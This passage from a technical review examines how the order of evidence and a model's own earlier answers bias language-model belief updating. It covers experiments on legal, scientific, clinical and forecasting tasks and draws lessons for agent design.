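The piece-by-piece group also stayed close to Bayes' rule, given their own estimates of how likely each piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty or innocent. Yet they showed a recency effect, even though Bayes' rule with fixed likelihoods gives the same answer in every order. The most likely explanation is that the order changed the likelihoods people stated. Small errors at each step could also have added up without showing in the comparison with Bayes' rule, because it restarted from each person's last stated belief.

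Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, ran a similar experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). They used six simplified Polish criminal cases from an earlier experiment with lawyers and laypeople. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. In 720 trials, each model rated guilt from 1 to 10, either once after reading everything or once after each part (stepwise updating). The table shows the average final ratings.

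| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, incriminating part first | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| One rating, incriminating part last | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| **Difference** | **0.84** | **1.23** | **0.23** |
| Two ratings, incriminating part first | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Two ratings, incriminating part last | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |
| **Difference** | **1.77** | **1.80** | **0.60** |

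Both models and the human participants gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last, and an extra rating in the middle widened the difference for all three. In GPT-4o, the extra rating also raised the final rating in both orders, which it didn't do in people. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order. When it gave only one rating, the difference was small and is hard to estimate from these averages, because the researchers assigned cases at random and the cases differed greatly in how guilty the defendant looked. An analysis that adjusted for the case still found a recency effect in GPT-5.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely changed the pattern in either model, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain it.

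People who rated guilt after each part of a Polish case showed recency, but Qiao and Lagnado's participants who judged after each set of four did not, even though the two tasks were almost the same. Qiao and Lagnado used a single case and asked for likelihoods at every judgment, which they suggest may have made people reason more carefully.

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths studied whether updating beliefs during the evidence, rather than only at the end, makes a difference for language models, as it does for people. Across many models, they found biases in the opposite direction from people's, and these were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

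Neither finding holds for the Polish cases, where the models leaned the same way as people and the newer model was less biased. These results show that a newer model isn't always more sensitive to order, but Bessis and colleagues compared only two models on one kind of task, which isn't enough to refute a trend across many models.

### Moving one result among ten

Legal cases have no correct probability of guilt, and swapping the halves of a case moves a lot of text at once. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) moved only one result. Each of their questions gives the results of related experiments and asks how likely a biological hypothesis is, for example that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The researchers put one result that strongly supported the hypothesis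 first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same order. All ten were in one prompt, so this is batch presentation.

The researchers took the belief when the strong result came first and subtracted the average belief when it came in the three later positions. They measured the difference in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of odds. Starting from a belief of 50%, a one-deciban increase is about 5.7 percentage points. A positive difference indicates primacy.

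| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.69 | +0.20 |
| Ibis0, trained from that model | +0.18 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0 with a numerical output | +1.01 | |
| GPT-5.6-sol | | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | | −0.27 |

These effects are small. Even the largest would move a 50% belief only to about 56%. GPT-5.6-sol had no detectable bias (95% interval from −0.29 to +0.23), and Claude Opus 5 had a slight bias toward later positions.

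Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 by rewarding it for a good Brier score on questions of this kind. Training cut the primacy effect from 0.69 to 0.18 decibans in the version that answers immediately. Written reasoning shifted both Qwen3 and Ibis0 toward later evidence by nearly the same amount, 0.49 and 0.45 decibans, though the Qwen3 figure is barely distinguishable from zero. In Ibis0, reasoning replaced a small primacy effect with a slightly larger recency effect, although Igoe and colleagues describe reasoning as reducing the bias.

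The version of Ibis0 with a numerical output uses a different final layer to produce a probability directly instead of writing it out as text. It had the best Brier score of all the models and also the largest order effect. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy would therefore have picked the model whose beliefs depended most on the order of the evidence.

The effects may not stay small when the evidence conflicts. In the belief-adjustment model, recency comes from the contrast between supporting and opposing items, but this test changed the position of one strong result among neutral ones. Igoe and colleagues paired supporting results with opposing ones in a separate test, but they averaged over both orders to remove any order effect. The large differences in the legal cases came from this kind of conflict. Order effects in opposite directions could also have canceled out over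 the 768 questions.

Comparing only the first and last positions would have missed some of the bias. In the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately, the strong result had about as much influence in tenth place as in first, but less in between.

### Points on a curve

In *Elicitation Matters*, models saw growing lists of points from an unknown curve and predicted its value elsewhere. The researchers ordered the same set of points in three ways: most informative first, least informative first, and randomly.

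Shuffling the points can't change the final prediction of the Gaussian process used for comparison, because it calculates that prediction from the whole set with one formula. The language models could end with different predictions when the same points came in a different order.

The order also affected the models' confidence as points came in, measured by the probabilities of the tokens in their answers. Confidence fell at first and then recovered, and the low point came earlier when the most informative points were first. The Gaussian process also became certain sooner with that order, so an effect of order isn't in itself an error. But the Gaussian process's uncertainty only shrank as consistent points came in. When every new point fits the same family of curves, the set of possible curves can't grow, so the temporary loss of confidence came from the model rather than the data.

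In other runs, the researchers inserted one point that contradicted the rest. The models recovered least when this point came late and few good points followed it. Those runs don't isolate the effect of order, because the contradictory point wasn't part of the original set. The models also answered without written reasoning, so it's unclear whether reasoning would have made their final predictions converge.

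### How position could matter inside a model

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, tokens take in information from other tokens through a process called attention. Under causal masking, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text.

This gives early tokens an advantage that grows with each layer. Take three tokens, and suppose each one attends equally to everything it can. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three. By then, the second token is already half made up of the first. In the next layer, the third token takes equal parts of these mixtures:

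| Share in the third token | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Real models learn where to attend, and they have extra connections that carry each token's own content forward, so the true shares are less uneven. But MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* also found that causal masking biases models toward the beginning of the input, even when the data contain no such bias, and that more layers amplify the effect.

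Position encodings, which mark where each token is, can instead favor later evidence. Some of them make attention weaken with distance, and the question usually comes at the end of the prompt, so the latest evidence is closest to it. According to MIT News, encodings that tie words more strongly to their neighbors can reduce the bias toward the beginning. Together, the two effects could favor evidence at both ends of a prompt over evidence in the middle, a pattern that researchers have often observed when models search long texts.

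Another explanation, from *Lost in the Middle* (2025), is that models favor the two ends because some tasks require recalling recent material and others require recalling material from much further back. On this account, the pattern is an adaptation to those tasks and not just a side effect of the architecture.

The scientific-evidence results also suggest that the bias depends on more than architecture. Qwen3 and the two versions of Ibis0 that write their answers have the same causal masking, yet their bias ranged from +0.69 to −0.27 decibans depending on training and written reasoning. Masking may create a tendency toward primacy, but a model's training and how it answers can outweigh that tendency.

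### Does causal masking make the bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that the order of the evidence changes a model's belief, and offer a proof that primacy is inevitable in any model that generates text one token at a time. They assume that attention is never negative and at least one token attends to an earlier one, that the model uses causal masking, and that its output depends on both the content and the position of its tokens. From this they conclude that for some input, reversing the tokens changes the output.

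That conclusion is little more than the third assumption restated. Any useful language model should respond differently to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so it satisfies both the assumption and the conclusion. But that doesn't mean the model will change its diagnosis when a doctor lists the same test results in another order. The proof also gives no minimum size for the effect.

The conclusion also doesn't establish primacy. Wu and colleagues define primacy as any difference between an input and its reversal, so a model with a pure recency bias would count as having it. To show that the bias favors early positions, they have to rely on a previous step, where they argue that these positions always receive more total attention than later ones. This is true if each token attends equally to everything it can, as in the three-token example, but not in general.

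For a counterexample, suppose there are three tokens. The first can attend only to itself. The second gives 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself. The third gives 5% to the first, 90% to the second and 5% to itself. The total attention received is then 1.15 for the first position, 1.80 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The second position receives the most, even though this arrangement satisfies the assumptions about attention and masking.

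A model with causal masking can still be completely unaffected by the order of the evidence. In the bag problem, imagine a one-layer model without position encodings, in which the final question attends equally to every draw. The model takes in the proportion of red balls, which is the same in every order, and can calculate the correct belief from that proportion and the number of draws. The third assumption is the one that rules out such a model.

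Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They put an irrelevant number in one of eight positions before asking for an estimate, and the estimates generally moved further toward the number when it came earlier. This is evidence of a primacy tendency in those models, which are all now old, but an irrelevant number isn't evidence about a hypothesis. Their claim that removing the bias requires an impractical amount of computing applies to exact averaging over all possible orders, which is only one remedy.

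### When a change of answer is correct

A different answer after reordering is an error only if the order carried no information. Order may suggest time, as with the tumor marker readings, or importance, as in a ranked list. Even without dates, a reader might reasonably take the last message as the most current. People seem to learn when favoring recent evidence is useful. Research reviewed in *Learning Myopia* found that their recency effects adapt when each outcome depends on the one before.

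A researcher can separate time from position by varying the dates and the printed order independently. With three monthly readings of a tumor marker, this takes four prompts:

| | Oldest printed first | Newest printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Rising marker | January 10, February 20, March 40 | March 40, February 20, January 10 |
| Falling marker | January 40, February 20, March 10 | March 10, February 20, January 40 |

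A model that uses the dates correctly gives the same answer across each row, and its answer is more worrying for the rising marker. If a model ignores the dates and reacts to the last number printed, its two highest answers are in the top-left and bottom-right cells.

Both lists on that diagonal end in 40, so the researcher can measure the effect of time by comparing the rows and the effect of position by comparing the diagonals.

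Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, applied the same logic to Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. The model read two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one. Fitch varied which document came first and which word carried which label, to cancel out any preference for a particular word. The model favored the first document in all ten versions of the test. This bias alone would give the first document's word a probability of 54% to 71%, depending only on the phrasing.

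When the documents' text described them as an official guideline and a fresh team update, those descriptions influenced the answer about four times as much as position did. Authority and freshness are grounds for trusting a source, so responding to them is reasonable, unlike the preference for whichever document came first. The test covered only 13 pairs of words, so the four-to-one ratio may not apply elsewhere.

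A changed answer can also be fairly harmless when the options are tied. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries. Swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the setup. A model that picks the first summary whenever it sees no difference will reverse its verdict on every tie. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) likewise distinguishes tie-breaking from a real distortion of preferences. Allowing the answer "equal" helps to distinguish the two, because a model that gives this answer in both orders has found a tie, while one that still picks the same position both times has a stronger bias.

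Asking the model for a probability likewise shows whether a shift in its belief is trivial, such as 51% to 49%, or serious, such as 80% to 40%.

Random variation can also look like an order effect, especially when a researcher reports the order gap, which grows with the number of orders even if order has no effect. If Qwen3-8B's answers vary as much as they did in Jhang's repeated questions, and follow a normal distribution, six answers to the same prompt would span about 22 points. The researcher should run a single order as many times as there are orders in the test, and count only the part of the order gap that exceeds that spread as order sensitivity.

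## Measuring the pull of the model's own earlier judgments

Under stepwise updating, the model can see its own earlier answers, which a batch prompt doesn't contain. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* relies on those earlier answers. At each step, the model writes down a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions it plans to investigate, and it sees all of this when new search results arrive. This preserves early mistakes as well as useful notes.

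Most multi-turn experiments, including BayesBench's active conversations, can't show how much a model's earlier answer affects its later ones, because other things change along with it. To isolate this effect, a researcher can keep the evidence fixed and vary only the earlier answer. They can hide it in one run and show it in another, replace it with a different number, or tell the model that someone else gave it.

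### When an earlier answer should count

It is rational for a model's earlier judgments to have some influence on its later ones. Under belief-only updating, the last belief is the model's only record of the earlier evidence, so ignoring it is a mistake, as models did in AutoDiscovery, an automated research system. An earlier answer can also help when the model can still see all the evidence. It may sum up a long calculation that the model won't repeat. And if each reading of the evidence contains some random error, the average of two readings is usually closer to the truth than a single reading.

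The influence becomes double counting when the model treats its earlier answer as extra evidence. In the bag problem, the correct belief after two red balls is 0.845, or odds of 49 to 9. Suppose a blue ball follows and all three draws are in view. The correct answer is 0.70, but a reasoner who starts from 0.845 and then multiplies in all three draws has used the red balls twice:

$$\frac{49}{9} \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{3}{7} = \frac{343}{27} \approx 12.7$$

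These odds correspond to a probability of 0.927, so the belief rose after evidence that should have lowered it. A reasoner who updates too little makes a different error and ends between 0.70 and 0.845.

### Hiding or showing the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude, then asked again in a second prompt. That prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, disagree or say nothing. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting versions.

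The researchers measured the model's confidence using token probabilities rescaled to match its actual accuracy. They applied Bayes' rule to the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy to calculate an expected final confidence. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below that value.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
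|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

The first row shows nearly pure double counting. The model had sampled its first answer from its own probabilities, so showing it that answer again added no information about the city. Its confidence still rose by 21 points, and it never changed its answer. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden.

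The model also overreacted to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, it lost 2.58 times as much confidence as it should have under Bayes' rule. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to 37%, and it would switch. When Gemma could see its first answer, its confidence rose by more than enough to offset this overreaction. GPT-4o's rose too little, and its confidence stayed 25 points too low. The same conversation format can therefore make one model respond too little to disagreement and another too much.

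Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the boost. Simple copying didn't explain it, because when they replaced correct answers to an easy question with wrong ones, the model changed 74.5% of them. Trusting text in the prompt over facts from training didn't explain it either. When the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer questions about invented cities, the model still changed its answer about half as often when that answer was visible as when it was hidden. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the first answer came from another model. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have contributed.

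OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden. This difference is harder to call irrational, because a visible answer may reflect earlier reasoning that is no longer available to the model. The result also comes from only 150 questions per version.

### Risk estimates in intensive care

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, ran a similar test on hospital records. They matched each of 1,000 intensive-care patients who later needed invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube, with a similar patient who didn't need it. They built 6,580 snapshots of these patients at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, leaving out any after ventilation began. For each snapshot, a model estimated the chance of ventilation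 in the next 24 hours.

The main model was Qwen3-8B, run without randomness or visible reasoning. In one condition, it received only the patient's data, as in a fresh cumulative prompt. In the other, it also received its assessment from the previous snapshot and had to keep or revise it. That assessment included a probability and the evidence for and against deterioration. This second condition resembles stepwise updating, except that the model received only the latest of its earlier assessments.

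Zeng and Zhang repeated the experiment with another set of patients and a different outcome, the start of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The table shows the effect of adding the previous assessment at every snapshot after each patient's first.

| | Ventilation | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Later snapshots | 4,580 | 4,444 |
| Error rose | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Error fell | 30.3% | 28.8% |
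| Error didn't change | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| Average change in estimated risk | +9.5 points | +10.0 points |
| Average change in error | +3.6 points | +3.4 points |

Here, error is the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the patient needed the treatment within 24 hours and 0% if not.

The larger errors could come from higher estimates alone, so they don't show that the model reasoned worse when it could see its earlier assessment. Raising an estimate by 10 points adds 10 points of error if the patient avoids ventilation and removes 10 if the patient needs it. By design, patients in at least half the snapshots were not ventilated in the next 24 hours. If this was true of 69% of the later snapshots, a uniform 9.5-point rise would produce the entire increase in error. If most patients had needed ventilation, the same rise would have reduced the average error.

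The upward shift is harder to explain. Staying near its previous estimate would not raise a model's average, unless the estimates made without seeing earlier ones were falling over the day. Counting alarming evidence twice or reacting more strongly to bad news could raise it.

The estimates were also poor in both conditions. AUROC, a standard measure, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-8B scored 0.545 without its earlier assessments and 0.541 with them. Its Brier scores were 0.281 and 0.284, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Predictions this weak provide little support for conclusions about accuracy, but they can still show whether an earlier answer influences a later one.

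### Replacing the earlier estimate

In a second experiment, Zeng and Zhang measured that influence directly. They kept each patient's data fixed and set the probability in the previous assessment to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, leaving the rest of that assessment blank. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points for ventilation and 24.5 for vasopressors. This result doesn't depend on how many patients needed treatment, so it is much stronger evidence than the change in error.

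The number should have had little influence. The patient data covered the previous 24 hours, and no snapshot came later than 24 hours after admission, so any earlier assessment rested on measurements that the prompt already summarized. The summaries gave only the latest, lowest, highest and median values and the number of readings, so an earlier assessment might have captured a detail they left out. This could justify a small shift, but hardly 26 points for a number given without reasons. A reasoner who took the number as a true prior and learned nothing from the data would have moved by the full 80 points, about three times as far as Qwen3-8B did.

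Zeng and Zhang also report that the average error was 26.2 points higher with misleading priors than with helpful ones. This restates the same finding, because for a yes-or-no outcome the difference in error must equal the difference between the two estimates.

They repeated only the first comparison, with and without the previous assessment, on other models. Average error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Among the estimates whose error changed, between 52.6% and 60.4% got worse, depending on the model. This share was lower in the larger of two Qwen3 models (57%, against 60%) and of two Mistral models (53%, against 58%), but slightly higher in the larger MedGemma model. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in use now.

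### Stronger reactions to worsening patients

In a third experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the previous assessment fixed and invented new breathing measurements. A "strong" worsening, for example, meant 14 more breaths a minute, oxygen saturation 7 percentage points lower, and 4 more liters of oxygen a minute. A strong improvement reversed these changes.

| Change in measurements | Worsening | Improving |
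|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The estimates almost always moved in the right direction, and stronger evidence moved them further. Bad news moved them more than good news, partly because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, bad news still had the larger effect for moderate and strong evidence, but good news had a slightly larger effect for subtle evidence.

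Bayes' rule doesn't predict equal changes on that scale either. From 20%, evidence favoring ventilation by 6 to 1 raises the estimate to 60%, half of the distance to 100%. Equally strong evidence against ventilation lowers it to 4%, four-fifths of the distance to 0%. A Bayesian would therefore seem to react more to good news (evidence against ventilation) when the starting estimate is low. Qwen3-8B instead reacted more to bad news, and the difference was largest for the patients with the lowest starting estimates.

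The greater uncertainty is whether the matched improvements and declines were equally strong evidence. A fall in oxygen saturation from 97% to 90% is alarming, but a patient at 97% can't improve by 7 points. The researchers limited the invented values to a plausible range, so some improvements were probably smaller than the matching declines. Even equal changes in a measurement can have very different likelihood ratios.

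Restating old measurements as new evidence left 97% of the estimates unchanged. So the model didn't count plainly repeated measurements twice, although it may simply have kept its previous estimate. An earlier probability is harder to recognize as a repeat because it doesn't show which measurements it came from.

### Two prompts and a filter

Zeng and Zhang tried two instructions to reduce the influence of the previous assessment. The first told Qwen3-8B to judge the current data and form its own estimate before considering the previous assessment. The second warned that the previous assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident. They reduced the pull toward the previous assessment by only 1.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. The first instruction did not reliably change average error, and the second increased it by 0.4 points.

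The first instruction may not have had a fair test. The model had to answer in the usual format without visible reasoning, so it had nowhere to write down an independent estimate before reading the old one.

Their third remedy, Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU), works outside the model. It takes two estimates for each snapshot, one made with the previous assessment and one without. It then scores each of seven breathing and blood measurements +1 if it has clearly worsened since the last snapshot, −1 if clearly improved and 0 otherwise, and adds up the scores. EVLU uses the estimate made with the previous assessment only if the total is large enough and is in the same direction as the difference between the two estimates. Otherwise, it uses the estimate made without the previous assessment.

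Without the filter, 60.4% of the estimates whose error changed got worse. When the filter required a total of at least 2 in either direction, this share fell to 46.9%. Keeping the same number of revisions at random would have left it at about 60%, so the filter did select better revisions. But it kept the influence of the previous assessment in only 5.6% of later snapshots. Raising the required total to 3 lowered the share of estimates that got worse to 41.6%, but kept that influence in only 1.7% of later snapshots.

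Even with a required total of 2, average error was no lower than if the model had never seen its earlier assessments. For this task, leaving out those assessments works just as well and needs only one estimate per snapshot. A filter like this would be more useful where the earlier assessment contains information missing from the current data.

### Keeping the first answer when the facts change

An early answer might also persist over a longer conversation. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB* with logic problems about made-up objects. In "default" problems, a general rule holds until an exception appears, just as we assume a bird can fly until we learn it is a penguin. In "inheritance" problems, members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them. After each new fact, the model answered yes, no or unknown to whether a conclusion held. Its earlier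 answers stayed in the conversation.

The anchoring rate is the share of problems in which the model's final answer was wrong and the same as its first answer. It covers only problems whose correct answer at the end differed from the one at the start.

| Model | Default problems | Inheritance problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.6% | 63.5% |
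| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.0% | 0.3% |

These rates don't isolate the pull of the first answer, because the models could always see that answer. A model that doesn't understand exceptions would also keep saying yes, and this may be true of GPT-5.1. After it had answered yes to a default problem, it gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time when the next fact should have weakened that conclusion, compared with 97.0% when the fact supported it. Giving GPT-5.1 the same facts together in a new prompt, without its earlier "yes", would show whether that answer caused the errors.

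A low anchoring rate doesn't guarantee that a model revises its answers promptly either, because the rate is based only on the first and last answers. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rates in the table but answered correctly after only 20.3% of the weakening facts in default problems.

With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's anchoring rate on default problems fell from 48.3% to 3.2%. Zeng and Zhang tested the same model without reasoning, so their results may overstate the problem for models that reason. However, o1-preview tended to stick to its visible answers, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always remove the effect.

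An earlier answer can also help. In default problems, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. Gemma 4 31B correctly recognized 97.0% of weakening facts when it had just answered the main question, but only 26.4% when it had to label the fact first. The researchers think the model worked out the label partly from the answer it had just given.

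### Beliefs that drift without new evidence

A researcher can also look for the influence of earlier answers without knowing the correct belief, by checking whether the law of iterated expectation holds at every step. If it does, the beliefs form a martingale, in which the expected next belief always equals the current one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{n+1} \mid b_1,\dots,b_n\,] = b_n$$

In the bag problem, the belief after one red ball is 0.70. The next ball has a 58% chance of being red, which would raise the belief to 0.845, and a 42% chance of being blue, which would lower it to 0.50. The expected belief after the next ball is still 0.70, because the fall is less likely than the rise but larger. If a reasoner expected more evidence to raise its belief on average, it should raise that belief now.

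*From Drift to Coherence* applies this test when no new evidence arrives. The researchers asked a model to list many answers to the same multiple-choice question in one response, and recorded the probability it gave each option before each answer. On commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This early drift violates the martingale condition. Most of it disappeared when the researchers first collected five separate answers from the model and put them in the prompt.

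Settling didn't make the beliefs accurate. Without those five answers, the most frequent option in the list was correct for 50.0% of the commonsense questions, compared with 78.0% when the model answered once. With them, accuracy returned to 78.0%. The martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient, since a model that always answers 50% also satisfies it.

The task also differs from stepwise updating in that the prompt asked for random draws from the model's beliefs and told the model to ignore its previous draws. Some of the drift may therefore come from an answer's place in the list rather than from what the earlier answers were.

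He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested models that reasoned at length or debated a copy of themselves. Another model read the text and estimated the belief at the start and at the end. The score M is the slope in a regression of the change in belief on the starting belief:

$$b_{\text{end}} - b_{\text{start}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{start}} + \text{error}$$

If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They found this widely in forecasts, moral and political questions, and predictions of which research papers a conference would accept. Where they could check the outcomes, higher values of M went with worse Brier scores. But M can be positive even when a model isn't defending its first opinion. If events that it first rates at 70% happen 90% of the time, good reasoning should raise those estimates, and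 that alone could make M positive.

The overreaction to new experimental results that *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found gives the opposite pattern, a negative M. The researchers also corrected a bias in the score. Suppose beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. Even a perfect Bayesian then gets

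$$M = -\frac{10^2}{20^2 + 10^2} = -0.2$$

because a belief that was measured too high by chance will tend to look lower the next time. The models still overreacted after the researchers corrected for this. Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores of He and colleagues, since it pushes M down.

The two findings are compatible if models become too confident when they reread their own reasoning and update too much when they get new data. Gemma 3 12B did both in the latitude experiment. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence without any new evidence, and contrary advice lowered its confidence too much.

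## Choosing what a multi-step system passes from one step to the next

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to gather evidence and act on it, for example by searching the web or questioning a user. Its developer must decide what the model reads at each step. If the model reads its own earlier answers, they may distort its beliefs, as they did with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. If it reads only a summary, the summary may omit information that matters later.

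The table compares four designs for a hypothetical agent. Its instructions take 500 tokens, each piece of evidence takes 300, a written belief takes 300, and the model's output takes 200 per step.

| Design | What the model reads at each step | Prompt length at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole history | Instructions, all the evidence, all its earlier output | 10,300 tokens |
| Reread the evidence in a fresh prompt | Instructions, all the evidence | 6,500 |
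| Pass on a written belief | Instructions, its last belief, the newest evidence | 1,100 |
| Calculate outside the model | Instructions, the newest evidence, any earlier evidence it depends on | 800 or more |

Over all 20 steps, the model reads 111,000 tokens in the first design, 73,000 in the second, and about 38,000 in the third, even with two model calls per step in the third. The difference in price can be smaller because some providers discount already-processed text at the start of a prompt. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its whole history. A full evaluation cost about $250 instead of roughly $1,000, partly because of this discount. A fresh prompt can get the same discount if new evidence always goes at the end.

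### A case with a repeated test

Suppose an agent is helping a doctor judge whether a patient has a disease, and the patient has a 10% chance of having it before any results arrive. Five results arrive one at a time, and the fourth is a rerun of the first blood test on the same sample. A positive blood test is nine times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Among people whose first test was positive, the rerun is also positive for 96% of those with the disease and 64% of those without it, so a second positive has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

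| Result | Likelihood ratio, given earlier results | Correct belief | Belief if the rerun counts as a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 10% | 10% |
| Blood test positive | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| Scan suspicious | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Culture negative | 1/3 | 40% | 40% |
| Rerun of the blood sample positive | 1.5 | 50% | 86% |
| Urine test positive | 2 | 67% | 92% |

The right answer is 67%, but an agent that doesn't know about the shared sample will reach 92%.

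### Keeping the whole history

In this design, the program adds each result and each of the model's replies to one conversation. When the rerun arrives, the conversation shows that the rerun used the same sample, so the model has the information needed to reach 67%. The conversation also includes the 50% the model stated just before the urine test. If the model starts from that 50% and multiplies in all five results, it ends at 95%.

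This design loses nothing until the conversation exceeds the model's context limit and the program has to cut something. To check whether the design is failing, the builder can copy a conversation, delete the model's earlier answers and ask the final question again. If the belief changes by more than it does between identical runs, the earlier answers are affecting it.

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, answers yes-or-no questions about future events and adds a written belief to the history at every step. One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would label the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50% and fell to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after reading about a presidential order and a change on Google Maps, then ended at 28% after finding that WorldAtlas uses static map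 images. The site didn't make the change. Other runs found different pages and ended at quite different probabilities, so the system averages five runs.

Murphy removed parts of the agent to see how much each contributed. The test used 400 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half about data such as share prices and temperatures. The score is 100 minus the average distance, in percentage points, between the forecast and the outcome, so always answering 50% scores 50.

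| Version | Market questions | Data questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 87.0 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| No written belief | 78.8 | 63.8 | 71.3 |
| No web search | 81.3 | 68.2 | 74.7 |
| Five searches at once, then one answer | 86.3 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| No search or other tools | 80.9 | 66.9 | 73.9 |

Removing the written belief lowered the average score by 6.9 points, or 5.1 in Murphy's question-by-question comparison. Both losses were larger than the loss from removing web search. This score rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes an event is 70% likely does best on average by answering 100%. But a logarithmic score, which doesn't reward exaggeration, also fell, from 54.1 to 43.3.

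Murphy reports that searching first and then reasoning once lowered scores the most. Nearly all of that loss came from the data questions, where this version of the agent barely beat always answering 50% and scored 13 points below the same model with no search or tools. The cause there was probably something other than the timing of the evidence, such as a failure to use the data series. On market questions, searching first did almost as well as the full agent, so these results are weak evidence for updating step by step.

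Murphy later revised the paper as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, with a more closely matched comparison. The written belief helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but not GPT-5.4, so builders have reason to test it on their own model.

The original agent also had a flaw that other systems could easily repeat. The model updated its belief and chose its next action in the same reply, before it saw the result of that action. If the agent ran out of steps, it returned a belief that did not reflect the last piece of evidence. Reserving one final model call for the answer prevents this.

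### Rereading the evidence in a fresh prompt

Here the program stores the evidence and, at each step, writes a new prompt containing all the evidence so far but none of the model's earlier answers. In the medical case, the prompt again shows that two results came from one sample, and it omits the earlier 50%, so the model can't mistakenly start from that figure.

If the agent needs a belief after every result, it reads 15 results in total instead of five. If it needs only a final answer, it can wait and read all five together, which is batch presentation.

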